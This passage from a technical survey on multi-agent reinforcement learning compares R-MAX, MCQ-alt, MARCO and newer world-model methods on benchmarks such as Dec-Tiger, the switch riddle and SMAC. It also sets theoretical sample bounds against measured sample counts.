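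When moves succeeded only 60% of the time, R-MAX still reached the optimal reward of about 5.3 per step in the first game, and nearly all its runs beat the other algorithms' best runs. A lower threshold shortened the learning period but slightly reduced the final reward. The second game needed higher thresholds. Bab and Brafman attribute this to its longer sequences of moves, which require a more accurate model.

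R-MAX did worse than FriendQ and OAL in a third game, where two agents on a 3 × 3 grid earn 10 for moving into adjacent cells and 5 for staying there. A good plan needs only a few states. FriendQ and OAL soon found them, while R-MAX went on to explore all the others. This advantage disappeared when moves were random, because the agents could no longer stay within a few states.

R-MAX also did badly with unfamiliar partners. In the random version of the first game, a FriendQ agent paired with an OAL agent earned 4.7 per step, compared with about 5 for matching agents. Pairs that included R-MAX earned much less, since each copy's plan depends on its partner carrying out the other half. Bab and Brafman recommend R-MAX when one designer controls all the agents and rewards during learning don't matter. They prefer FriendQ for unknown partners, or when the state space is too large for repeated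 planning.

A fourth game, on a line of five cells, had two to five agents. R-MAX again earned the most, followed by FriendQ and then OAL. Bab and Brafman chose this game because its table grows slowly with the number of agents, so the results provide little evidence about the exponential growth in the bounds.

### Zero-sum games

Bab and Brafman compared R-MAX with FoeQ and WoLF in games between opponents. FoeQ is a form of Q-learning that maximises the reward an agent can guarantee. WoLF ("win or learn fast") stores values only for an agent's own actions and changes its policy faster when it is losing.

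In one game, an attacker tries to get past a defender to the right-hand column of a 3 × 3 grid. The value of the game is about 21.4 per step for the attacker. All three algorithms came close to this value when both players used the same one. R-MAX with a threshold of 50 reached it within a million rounds, although about 360 of its 1,200 table entries were still unknown when the run ended after four million rounds.

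A second version has five rows, with higher rewards for the attacker towards the bottom. FoeQ found the smaller rewards at the top first and continued to attack and defend there. R-MAX with a threshold of 50 learned the equilibrium policies.

When a FoeQ attacker played an R-MAX defender in this version, R-MAX had marked only 88 of 1,125 entries as known after four million rounds, compared with 761 when it played a copy of itself. This is consistent with the R-MAX theorem as long as R-MAX earns at least about the value of the game. In the 3 × 3 game, the FoeQ attacker earned about 17 per step for most of the run, well below the value.

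WoLF was a stronger opponent. In the 3 × 3 game, it earned more than its share until R-MAX finished learning, and R-MAX finished in only three of the six combinations of role and threshold. R-MAX keeps the same policy until another entry becomes known, which gives WoLF time to find a best response. The theorem allows these losses during learning. WoLF's advantage also depended on the rewards. When Bab and Brafman removed some of the intermediate rewards from the five-row game, the WoLF attacker earned less than the value until the two algorithms converged.

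Random moves made the threshold more important. In a game of tag, the escaping player should always move left in one state. R-MAX's learned policies moved left there with an average probability of 0.45 at a threshold of 50, 0.75 at 100 and 0.85 at 200. Even so, R-MAX's average reward was within 0.2 of the game's value.

### Dec-Tiger with no sight of the state

Banerjee and colleagues tested MCQ-alt, in which two agents take turns learning a best response. One test problem was Dec-Tiger, where each agent can listen for a tiger or open one of two doors. In the version that *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) describes, listening gives the tiger's correct side 85% of the time. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door.

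The agents share the rewards below. The values 20 and −2 come from *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, and the larger penalties come from *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (2023).

| | Partner listens | Partner opens treasure door | Partner opens tiger door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent listens | −2 | 9 | −101 |
| Agent opens treasure door | 9 | 20 | −100 |
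| Agent opens tiger door | −101 | −100 | −50 |

With three steps, the best plan is for both agents to listen twice. Each then opens the door away from the tiger if its two reports agree, and listens again if they don't. This earns 5.19 on average.

The agents first spent 200,000 episodes learning initial policies that ignore their observations. Without information, they earn −15 on average if both open the same door, so they should always listen, which earns −2 per step. Banerjee and colleagues report that the initial policies had a relative error of 2.67 over four steps, where relative error is the shortfall from the optimum divided by the optimum. This matches always listening, which earns −8 over four steps, compared with an optimum of 4.8.

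The rewards show how two turns can solve the three-step problem:

1. Both agents always listen, and the team earns −6.
2. The first agent learns to open a door after two matching reports, which raises the total to −0.28.
3. The second agent learns to do the same, and the total reaches 5.19.

Banerjee and colleagues gave each agent one turn and averaged the results over 50 runs, with visit thresholds from 10 to 1,000. The last column below lists the smallest number of episodes in which one agent could try every action often enough after every full-length history.

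| Steps | Result | Fewest episodes per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Optimal with thresholds of 200 or more | 21,600 at a threshold of 200 |
| 4 | Optimal with a threshold of 1,000 | 648,000 |
| 5 | Not optimal at any threshold tested | 3.9 million at a threshold of 1,000 |

For any given threshold, the error grew with the number of steps. Banerjee and colleagues take this as evidence that the threshold must increase with the horizon, though more slowly than their theorem suggests. Only two horizons had a threshold that worked, which is too few to establish the form of that growth. The failure at five steps could also have occurred because alternating best responses stopped at a local optimum, which more samples would not fix. Computing the same two best responses exactly from the known model would show which explanation is right.

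The comparison method was concurrent Q-learning, in which both agents learn at once. It solved the three-step problem only when it had as many episodes as MCQ-alt used with a threshold of 1,000. It did not solve the four-step problem, where its error sometimes rose with more training. Banerjee and colleagues matched the two methods' episode counts using the length of MCQ-alt's turns, which excludes the 200,000 episodes used for MCQ-alt's initial policies.

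Dec-Tiger also shows why random initial policies work badly. A partner that opens doors at random keeps moving the tiger, so the learner's observations are soon out of date.

Neural-network learners have also performed poorly on Dec-Tiger. In *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023), their averages on the four-step problem ranged from about −15 to 0.

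### Recycling Robots and unreachable histories

The other test problem, Recycling Robots, comes from Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2007). Two robots collect cans, and each has a battery that is either high or low. A robot can look for a small can alone, recharge, or try to pick up a large can, which takes both robots. It sees its own battery level but not its partner's.

Here, for any given threshold, MCQ-alt's error fell as the number of steps grew from three to five. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this partly to histories that can never occur, which made up 27.9% of all histories for three steps, 39.8% for four and 47.8% for five. Dec-Tiger had no such histories.

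A robot that has just recharged never sees a low battery, so one of the six combinations of action and observation is impossible. Histories that contain that combination make up 27.9%, 39.8% and 49.8% of the total, which explains the published percentages except for a small difference at five steps. The number of possible histories still grows exponentially, by a factor of about five per step instead of six.

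MCQ-alt also ran more episodes on longer problems at the same threshold, because it had more histories to visit. The falling error therefore doesn't mean that longer problems needed less data. MCQ-alt was again more efficient than concurrent Q-learning, but it nearly always ended at a local optimum, and its average error never reached zero.

### Newer tests with memory or shared information

The agents in Liu and Zhang's method share information, so its score of 13.06 on three steps of Dec-Tiger is not comparable with MCQ-alt's scores. Without sharing, agents can score at most 5.19. On box pushing, the method beat two earlier methods over four to seven steps, but over three steps it earned 62.78 and one of the earlier methods earned 64.22. Liu and Zhang nevertheless write that it consistently beat both.

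*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses R-MAX to influence an opponent who is also learning. In the game tested, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match. What the opponent has learned so far is hidden, so the table uses the last h actions instead. The paper's theorem predicts 16 times as many samples for each increase of one in h, and the paper reports that runs with h = 2, 3 and 4 agree with this. The support is weak because the experiment used only three random seeds and a simplified table with just 2^h states, for which R-MAX's S²A bound grows fourfold rather than 16-fold with each increase.

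The most recent comparison of optimistic learners involves a single agent whose reward depends on what it has already done. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) give the agent errands on a grid, such as fetching a letter, then a coffee, and delivering both. The agent sees its position and which stages are complete, so nothing relevant is hidden.

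Ordinary R-MAX treats each combination of position and stage as a new state, so it must relearn how to move around the building at every stage. The QR-Max algorithm learns the movements once and uses them for all stages. The table gives the number of steps, averaged over ten seeds, before the learned policy was statistically indistinguishable from the optimum.

| Task | QR-Max | R-MAX | Best version of UCBVI |
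|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and coffee, 10 × 10 grid | 14,483 | 49,759 | 142,015 |
| Office with obstacles, 12 × 9 | 24,222 | 272,080 | 250,800 |
| Two coffee machines, 15 × 15 | 20,150 | 82,000 | 80,160 |

QR-Max needed between 3 and 11 times fewer steps than R-MAX. Both use a threshold of 39 visits and the same kind of optimism, so the difference is good evidence that sharing the movement model helps. UCBVI was no faster overall than R-MAX, despite having a much better bound. This comparison is less clear because Trapasso and colleagues chose the threshold of 39 by experiment, while UCBVI mostly ran with the settings recommended in its original paper.

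### Where exact tables stop working

Experiments with exact tables often run out of memory before they run out of samples. Fung and colleagues could not fit the full version of their table into memory even for the heads-or-tails game, and could not test the larger games from earlier work. Trapasso and colleagues report that on a 15 × 15 grid with 250 steps, posterior sampling needs about 50.6 million table entries, compared with 204,000 for QR-Max. Nearly all of the difference arises because posterior sampling keeps a separate transition table for each step.

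Continuous states don't fit into a table. Steier gives the example of CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Dividing each of these four numbers into ten ranges gives 10,000 states. For 100 steps and a shortfall of 10% of the maximum reward, the best possible tabular rate, SAH³/ε², is 200 million episodes before constants and logarithms. With eight numbers instead of four, the number of episodes would be 10,000 times larger.

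Trapasso and colleagues also tested a version of QR-Max that groups continuous states automatically. It came close to the optimum in about 50 episodes on small navigation tasks, where a neural network needed more than 500. The guarantee for this version requires every group to contain only states that are close together and behave similarly, which the grouping method makes likely but does not ensure.

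## Experiments with neural networks on multi-agent benchmarks

A neural network computes its predictions from a description of the state instead of looking them up in a table, so it can make predictions for states that weren't in its training data. Counting arguments can't guarantee that those predictions are right, so for large problems the evidence has to come from experiments. The experiments closest to the team theorem are those on MARCO ("Multi-Agent RL with Centralized Models and Exploration"), a method that Zhang and colleagues published in the same paper as Adapted R-MAX.

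### How MARCO works

MARCO learns a model of the whole Dec-POMDP from recorded states and joint actions. Separate networks predict the next state, the reward, the agents' observations and whether the episode ends. Training then runs in a loop.

1. The team plays at random in the real environment to provide the first data.
2. The learner fits the networks to all the data so far. It trains several copies of the network that predicts the next state, known as an ensemble: five for the switch riddle and three for a larger task.
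3. It trains the agents' policies inside the model with an ordinary model-free algorithm. It picks a copy at random for the simulation, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of any one copy.
4. Also inside the model, it trains a separate exploration policy. The reward for this policy is the predicted task reward plus λ times the variance of the ensemble's predictions, with λ = 2.
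5. The exploration policy collects more data in the real environment, and the learner returns to step 2 until it reaches its limit on samples.

The copies tend to disagree more where data are scarcer, so their variance serves as a measure of the model's uncertainty. The exploration policy takes the true state as input, which helps it return quickly to the edge of the states already explored. The policy has one part for each agent, so the learner never has to list all the joint actions.

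| | Adapted R-MAX | MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Counts for each state and joint action | Neural networks |
| Sign that something is unknown | Fewer than m tries | Disagreement between copies |
| Optimism | Highest reward for every unknown pair | Bonus proportional to the disagreement |
| Data collection | The agents, each using its own history | An exploration policy that sees the state |
| Planning | Comparison of every joint policy | Model-free learning inside the model |

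The polynomial bound applies only to the middle column, and only with the repair to the treatment of unknown pairs. No theorem limits the errors of MARCO's networks on unfamiliar states. The copies can also agree on a wrong prediction, which removes the bonus where the agents need it most. Model-free learning inside the model may stop at a local optimum.

MARCO may need fewer samples than the theorem's worst-case bound, which covers every pair of a state and a joint action. Zhang and colleagues point out that a team problem often has many optimal joint policies, each of which uses only a small part of the state space. A model that is accurate around one of them is enough, and the predicted task reward in step 4 keeps the exploration policy near the states that matter.

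### Results on three communication tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested MARCO on three tasks in which agents have to communicate. One is the switch riddle with three prisoners and six days. In another, the prisoners must first cross a bridge, which takes at least three steps. Each prisoner sees only his own position and can move left, move right or end the episode with no reward. The episode lasts nine steps, so a team that crosses without delay has six days left for the riddle.

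The last task is a reference game with two agents and three coloured landmarks. Each agent should move to its own landmark, but only its partner knows which one that is. At every step, each agent chooses one of five movements and one of ten messages. Positions are continuous, so the theorem does not cover this game even when states are recorded.

For each task, the baseline was the most sample-efficient of three model-free algorithms, and MARCO used the same algorithm inside its model. The three were independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment; VDN, which adds the agents' individual values to get a team value; and QMIX, which combines those values with a network that also receives the state. The results are averages over eight runs.

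| Task | Baseline | Baseline's samples | MARCO's samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch riddle | Independent Q-learning | About 200,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Switch riddle with bridge | VDN | About 600,000 | 50,000 | 12 |
| Reference game | QMIX | About 1 million | 50,000 | 20 |

The paper's text gives the 10,000-sample result for the riddle with the bridge, but the figure caption gives it for the riddle without the bridge. The caption must be right, because MARCO stopped collecting data at 10,000 samples without the bridge and at 50,000 with it.

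MARCO's policies needed about as many training steps as the baseline's, but nearly all of those steps took place in the model. In the plain riddle, MARCO took 10,000 real samples and trained for about 200,000 steps in the model. The baseline's exploration schedule was also designed for a longer run. Its share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 100,000 steps, so it still acted randomly about 90% of the time after 10,000 steps. A schedule designed for 10,000 samples might have narrowed the gap.

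### What the exploration policy contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of MARCO to see which mattered, again with eight runs each. Without the exploration policy, the agents collected data with their own current policies plus 10% random actions, and MARCO failed to solve the bridge task. With the exploration policy but without the bonus (λ = 0), MARCO learned a suboptimal policy.

The bridge explains both failures. If all three prisoners act at random, the chance that nobody ends the episode at a given step is (2/3)³, or about 30%. (The paper gives this figure as the chance that somebody does.) The fastest crossing requires each prisoner to choose "right" three times in a row, which happens in one episode out of 19,683. Ten thousand random steps make up about 7,000 episodes, so the chance that they include at least one such crossing is about 30%. Without an incentive to explore,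 the learner gets almost no data on the riddle itself.

These tests show that the bonus matters in a task where random exploration is nearly hopeless. Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison for the other two tasks, so it is unclear how much the bonus contributed to the 20-fold savings there. Also, removing the exploration policy takes away both the bonus and access to the true state.

The paper reports two limitations. The exploration policy uses the state, so it may collect data in places that the agents would never reach by acting on their own observations. Learning a model also takes extra computing time, although every run finished within 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

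### From millions of samples to a few hundred thousand

When MARCO appeared, the usual large benchmarks were Hanabi and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see every hand except their own. In SMAC, each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues cite both as tasks on which model-free learners often needed millions or billions of samples.

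Model-based methods now work with far fewer real interactions. Some, such as MAMBA and MARIE, train policies on simulated experience, as MARCO does. Others, such as MAZero, search the learned model for good joint actions, much as a chess program looks ahead. MATWM, which also trains on simulated experience, uses the fewest real interactions. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it solves SMAC battles and tasks from two other collections with as few as 50,000. *MetaMind* (2026) reports that its method, also called MetaMind, won 80% of its battles after 200,000 steps on a map with three units against five, compared with 75% for MARIE.

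*MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) compares two recent world models with model-free methods at equal budgets. The paper's own method, also called MA-JEPA, predicts a compressed version of each agent's next observation instead of the observation itself. DMAWM is the world model from *Learning Disentangled Multi-Agent World Model for Decentralized Control*. MAPPO is a widely used model-free method that updates its policy from recent experience. The table gives the percentage of battles won on five of the eight maps.

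| Battle | Steps | MA-JEPA | DMAWM | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers against 1 spine crawler | 100,000 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 14 |
| 8 marines on each side | 100,000 | 92 | 92 | 66 | 83 |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 100,000 | 74 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 200,000 | 78 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 400,000 | 66 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

On the easiest map, MAPPO won every battle without a model. On the three hardest maps, neither model-free method shown had won a battle by the time the world models were winning most of theirs. The differences between the two world models are less certain because each result comes from at most three runs. DMAWM's win rate on the last map had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points across runs.

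MA-JEPA fell furthest behind DMAWM when three stalkers fought four zealots, where a unit must repeatedly approach, hit and retreat. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that this sequence is longer than their simulated rollouts. If so, agents can fail to learn a tactic that takes many steps even when the model is good enough over a few.

This early advantage may disappear as model-free methods get more data. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) tested a version of MAMBA on 24 SMAC configurations in which the team also had to limit a cost. At 100,000 interactions, it had a higher win rate than both model-free baselines on 22 of them. With one million interactions, one of those baselines, a form of MAPPO that handles constraints, was roughly level. With five million, the MAPPO baseline was ahead on both cost and win rate in 18 configurations. It failed to catch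 up in five, all on maps where it still won less than 1% of its battles.

Methods may also succeed on SMAC partly because its battles vary little. SMACv2, the successor to SMAC, randomises the starting positions and varies the units in each team, according to *STAIRS-Former* (2026). *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) describes a world-model method that performs well on the original SMAC but won only 0.3% of its battles on a five-against-five SMACv2 map after 287,000 steps. The paper suggests that longer training and changes to how the method uses its model may be necessary.

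### Training without the true state

MARCO's model depends on the recorded state, as the theorem does. Most of its successors work from the agents' own observations instead:

- MA-JEPA predicts what happens next from all the agents' local summaries and their joint action. Its critic, which estimates values during training, also uses only these summaries.
- MARIE gives each agent a local model and combines all the agents' representations centrally, as described in *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation Are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models*.
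- MAMBA's local models exchange messages.
- MATWM has a module that predicts what an agent's teammates will do.
- DMAWM has a shared model of the environment, whose predictions it aligns with what each agent infers from its own observations.
- MAZero searches a learned model, so its search does not require the simulator's true state.

QMIX, by contrast, receives the state in training, and it won no battles on the three hardest maps in the table. Access to the state was therefore not enough for learning quickly on SMAC, nor was it necessary. A likely reason is that SMAC's observations are informative. Units see the positions and health of everything nearby, and a team's combined view probably covers most of what matters in a fight. SMAC is much closer to a problem with revealing observations than to a combination lock. The results are weak evidence about tasks such as the light with a hidden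 ten-step countdown, where the agents' current observations leave out something essential.

None of this gives the newer methods a polynomial sample bound. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that the transitions in a simplified version of their model converge to the true ones, but only with unlimited data and if the transitions are linear with normally distributed noise. In *MATCHA*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a search-based successor to MAZero and prove that its search never lowers the expected return. This proof assumes that the learned model and values are already exact, so it leaves open how many samples are needed to make them so.

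### Exploration bonuses at scale

The bonuses in proofs for the tabular case depend on visit counts. With images or continuous positions, the exact same state rarely recurs, so researchers replace the count with an estimate, such as the pseudo-count. A network or other model assigns a probability to each state, and the learner calculates the pseudo-count from how much that probability rises after one more visit. For example, if a state has come up in 10 of 1,000 steps, one more visit raises its probability from 10/1,000 to 11/1,001, and the formula gives a count of 10. The bonus is then proportional to 1/√10. Unlike a real count, the pseudo-count also gives sensible values for new states that resemble earlier ones.

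*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested pseudo-counts and other bonuses on 60 single-agent Atari games. All the agents used the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and differed only in how they explored. The simplest alternative was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one.

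On Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, three of the four bonuses reached about 5,000 points while ε-greedy did poorly. On six other games that researchers had classified as hard to explore, however, no bonus was visibly better than ε-greedy, and ε-greedy was clearly ahead on one of them. Over all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt by about as much on others.

Ali Taïga and colleagues considered two possible explanations for the bonuses' weak results. Researchers usually tune the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, which might cause too much exploration elsewhere, but tuning on five other games did not change the conclusion. The bonuses might also need more data, but increasing training from 200 million to one billion frames did not help on the hard games.

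Tests with teams gave broadly similar results. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared 11 algorithms, four of which add an exploration method to one of the others. The next table shows each score with and without the added method. In the foraging tasks, agents must find food on a grid and collect it together. In the warehouse task, four robots deliver shelves.

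| Exploration method | Added to | Foraging, 8 × 8 grid | Foraging, 12 × 12 grid | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMC (curiosity) | QPLEX | 0.63 → 0.00 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 11.7 → 0.0 |
| CDS (diversity between agents) | QPLEX | 0.63 → 0.00 | 0.98 → 0.91 | 11.7 → 27.4 |
| MASER (subgoals) | QMIX | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.89 → 0.01 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| EOI (individuality) | MAA2C | 0.98 → 0.00 | 0.81 → 0.34 | 6.9 → 12.1 |

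The smaller grid is harder because it has three agents, while the larger one has two. Some scores vary widely between runs, particularly in the warehouse. Even so, EMC, MASER and EOI did worse than the standard methods on most benchmarks, including tasks with rare rewards, where these methods ought to help. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that EMC and MASER fail because they use estimated values to direct exploration. Before the agents have found any reward, these estimates can lead them anywhere.

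Bonuses help when an agent would otherwise never collect the data it needs. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives an example in which a single agent on a hidden path loses reward whenever it falls off and gains reward only at the end. Without a bonus, the agent learned to stay in the safe area until time ran out. In three settings where it had failed this way, one kind of bonus led to success in every run and another in most runs. MARCO's bridge is a similar case, since random play almost never reaches the riddle.

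The weight of the exploration bonus is a particular problem for teams. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nearly all methods give every agent the same fixed weight throughout training, whether or not that agent's bonus is a reliable guide. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), too large an exploration budget disrupted coordination, and a budget of zero stopped exploration. A budget that adjusted to the team's progress worked better than either. Replacing the method's measure of novelty with pseudo-counts made the results worse.

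Some successful methods use a different kind of optimism from R-MAX's. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give extra weight to good outcomes when evaluating policies, and report better coordination on cooperative benchmarks. This weighting can help a team avoid settling for a safe but mediocre joint policy. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimistic estimates only to choose exploratory actions, and reports that this improves both VDN and QMIX on SMAC. Neither method adds a novelty bonus to the reward, so these results are not evidence for the kind of bonus used in the proofs.

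Given these mixed results, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends starting with a standard method and adding special exploration only if the standard method performs poorly.

### Why the comparisons are hard to interpret

A method can appear to need fewer samples because it makes more updates per sample. Ye and colleagues varied the number of updates per environment step in MATCHA. Within a reasonable range, more updates let it learn from fewer samples, but computing time grew roughly in proportion. A fair test of a world model would therefore include a model-free baseline that also makes many updates per sample. MAPPO is a poor choice because it learns mainly from its latest experience, while methods with a large replay buffer can reuse old data many times.

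The choice of network also affects scores. In an image-based task from Papadopoulos and colleagues, the same algorithm scored 991 with a pretrained image network and 847 with one trained from scratch. In the Atari tests, the older bonuses scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge with Rainbow than in their original papers. Ali Taïga and colleagues concluded that recent gains on that game may come more from changes in architecture than from better exploration.

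MATCHA learned from fewer samples than MAZero and did especially well on Overcooked, a cooking game with rare rewards. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because its new search method explores better. However, when they put an existing search method, Gumbel MCTS, into the same system, it was about as sample-efficient, so the new search cannot be the whole explanation.

Tuning is harder to make equal. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used the settings recommended by each method's inventors, often for SMAC, which may have put the exploration methods at a disadvantage on other tasks, though they report that preliminary tests showed no significant effect. Reusing a bonus weight from another paper also works poorly, because methods scale their bonuses differently. *Conditionally Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a more careful design,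 building all the methods on the same code, changing only the exploration part where possible, and tuning the settings in each environment before the final runs.

Training time and sample count are separate measures of efficiency. On one SMAC map, MATCHA won nearly 80% of its battles after 250 minutes, while MAZero and MAMBA had won none. Much of that difference comes from speed. On a fast version of SMAC, MAZero processed about 3.5 steps per second and MATCHA about 64, so 100,000 steps would take MAZero nearly eight hours and MATCHA 26 minutes. Faster training makes it easier to run more than three seeds, but it doesn't reduce the number of samples a method needs.

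## Bounds compared with measured sample counts

Two of the theorems for teams cover problems that also appear in their papers' experiments. The bound for Adapted R-MAX applies to the switch riddle, and the bound for MCQ-alt applies to Dec-Tiger. The calculations below, which are not from the papers, put each problem's numbers into the published formula and set every unspecified constant to 1, so they give only a rough idea of each bound's size.

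### The switch riddle

The riddle has 24 states and four joint actions that matter in each. Vmax and 1/(1−γ) both equal 6 because there are six days. Rewards are rescaled to between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The bound for Adapted R-MAX is then calculated as follows.

1. A pair of state and joint action becomes known after about 31.6 × 6² × 6² / 0.1², or 4.1 million, tries.
2. There are 96 pairs, so the team can try unknown pairs about 390 million times.
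3. A bad episode may have only a small chance of reaching an unknown pair. This multiplies the total by Vmax·ln(1/δ)/ε, or about 180.

The theorem therefore allows about 7 × 10¹⁰ bad episodes. Zhang and colleagues found that MARCO learned the best joint policy from 10,000 steps, which is at most 10,000 episodes. The bound is at least seven million times larger. Part of that gap may come from the difference in algorithms, since the experiments used MARCO rather than Adapted R-MAX.

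Even 7 × 10¹⁰ episodes would not guarantee that the prisoners learn to use the light. The theorem guarantees a policy whose value is within 2ε of the best, measured in rescaled rewards. Rescaling changes rewards of −1, 0 and +1 to 0, ½ and 1, which halves every difference in value. With ε = 0.1, the policy can therefore fall 0.4 short of the best in the original rewards, and always announcing on day six, without using the light, is within that margin. Setting ε to 0.05 rules out that plan but makes the bound eight times larger.

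### Dec-Tiger

For three steps, with Rmax rounded to 100, a value error of 1 and δ = 0.05, the published formula for MCQ-alt's visit threshold gives N ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰. This figure leaves out the term for the rarest hidden case, which would multiply it by about 370. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, N = 200 was enough to find the best joint policy.

The next table shows how much each bound grows when only one input changes. "Actions" means joint actions for the riddle and each agent's own actions for Dec-Tiger.

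| Change | Riddle, Adapted R-MAX | Dec-Tiger, MCQ-alt |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many states | × 3.6 | × 18 |
| Twice as many actions | × 2.0 | × 1.1 |
| Twice as many observations per agent | No change | × 79 |
| Twice as many steps | × 32 | × 390 |
| Half the allowed error | × 8 | × 4 |
| Half the allowed failure probability | × 1.3 | × 1.05 |

The number of steps matters most in both cases. In the riddle it is raised to the fifth power, contributing a factor of 7,776, and the accuracy contributes another factor of 1,000. Without these two factors the formula would give about 9,000, which is close to MARCO's count only by coincidence. The failure probability matters much less, since reducing it from 5% to one in a million would make the riddle's bound only about six times larger.

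For Dec-Tiger, the largest factor in the bound is (Rmax/ε)², which is 10,000. The penalty for opening the wrong door is about 100 times the allowed error, and the proof has to allow for rewards varying that much everywhere.

### Where the gap comes from

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that policies usually settle long before the estimated values do. In Dec-Tiger, for example, suppose the first agent already opens a door after two matching reports, and the second agent is learning. At the last step, after two matching reports of its own, opening the door is worth 11.1 on average and listening is worth 3.7. The second agent only needs to learn which value is larger, so it doesn't have to estimate either one to within 1.

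| What the estimates must achieve | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| Published threshold | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| All values within 1, using Hoeffding's inequality directly | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| Last-step rewards accurate enough to choose correctly | 4,500 |
| Measured | 200 |

The step from the first row to the second removes slack in the proof. The step to the third requires only that the agent choose correctly, rather than that its value estimates be accurate. The last drop is possible because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable rewards that fit in the range, and Dec-Tiger's rewards vary less. The true advantage of opening the door is 7.3, and with 200 visits its estimate has a standard error of about 2.2. The agent would make the wrong choice about once in 1,000 times with 200 visits and about once in 20 with 50 visits, so a measured threshold of 200 is roughly as expected.

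A general theorem can't use this calculation, because the theorem must also hold for problems in which the two actions are almost equally good. The learner isn't told beforehand which kind of problem it has.

In the riddle, the probabilities that take millions of tries to estimate hardly affect the choice of policy. The team's code for the light leads to an announcement on the first day by which all three have visited, which is the best possible result for any sequence of visitors. If the warden picked the prisoners with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the value would fall from 0.74 to 0.62, but the code would still be optimal. Chance differences between entries could still mislead a learner with a separate table entry for each pair, so it would need more than one try of each, but fewer than four million.

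The theorem also requires accuracy for every pair the team might try. If the light is off at the start, the code uses only 18 of the 96 pairs. The other 78 include announcing on the first day, which the team could stop exploring after a few tries.

Unreachable histories have a similar effect, because MCQ-alt's formula counts them too. Banerjee and colleagues think this is why the number of hidden cases in Recycling Robots grows much more slowly than their theorem assumes.

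Finally, a tabular model estimates each state's transitions separately, so data from one state doesn't improve the estimates for another. In the riddle, the next visitor is drawn in the same way whatever the prisoners do. If 10,000 steps are spread evenly over 96 pairs, each pair gets about 100, and the typical error in a probability of one third is nearly five percentage points. A model that uses the same rule for every pair can use all 10,000 steps for one estimate, which reduces the error to about half a percentage point. A neural network could pool the data in this way.

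Lower bounds are no better at predicting how many samples a particular problem needs. For one agent that sees the state, the lower bound of Strehl and colleagues is about 59,000 bad steps with the riddle's numbers, nearly six times MARCO's whole training budget. These figures are consistent because the bound means that some problem of this size is that hard for the learners it covers, and the riddle is easier.

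A low measured count is consistent with an upper bound, which only limits how many mistakes the learner can make. Refuting the bound for Adapted R-MAX would require runs that exceed it more often than δ permits. Nobody could repeat a run of 7 × 10¹⁰ episodes many times, and even then the bound's unspecified constant would leave the result in doubt.

### Testing whether bounds predict difficulty

A bound could be millions of times too high and still be useful if it were larger for harder problems. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested this for a single agent that sees the state. They tabulated every state, transition and reward for 155 deterministic problems: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen video-game benchmark and 33 on simple grid worlds. Episodes had between 10 and 200 steps, and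 some problems had tens of millions of states.

They then ran two standard neural-network learners for up to five million steps on each problem. DQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning, and PPO is the single-agent method that MAPPO is based on. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 problems and DQN in 117.

Each action has an average reward that follows if the agent takes it and then acts at random until the episode ends. Surprisingly, the tables showed that always choosing the action with the highest such average is optimal in 104 of the 155 problems. PPO solved 80 of those 104 problems, but only 15 of the other 51.

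Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called GORP ("Greedy Over Random Policy"), which chooses one action at a time:

1. From the current point in the episode, it tries every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence it acts at random until the end. It does this m times per sequence and averages the total rewards.
3. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

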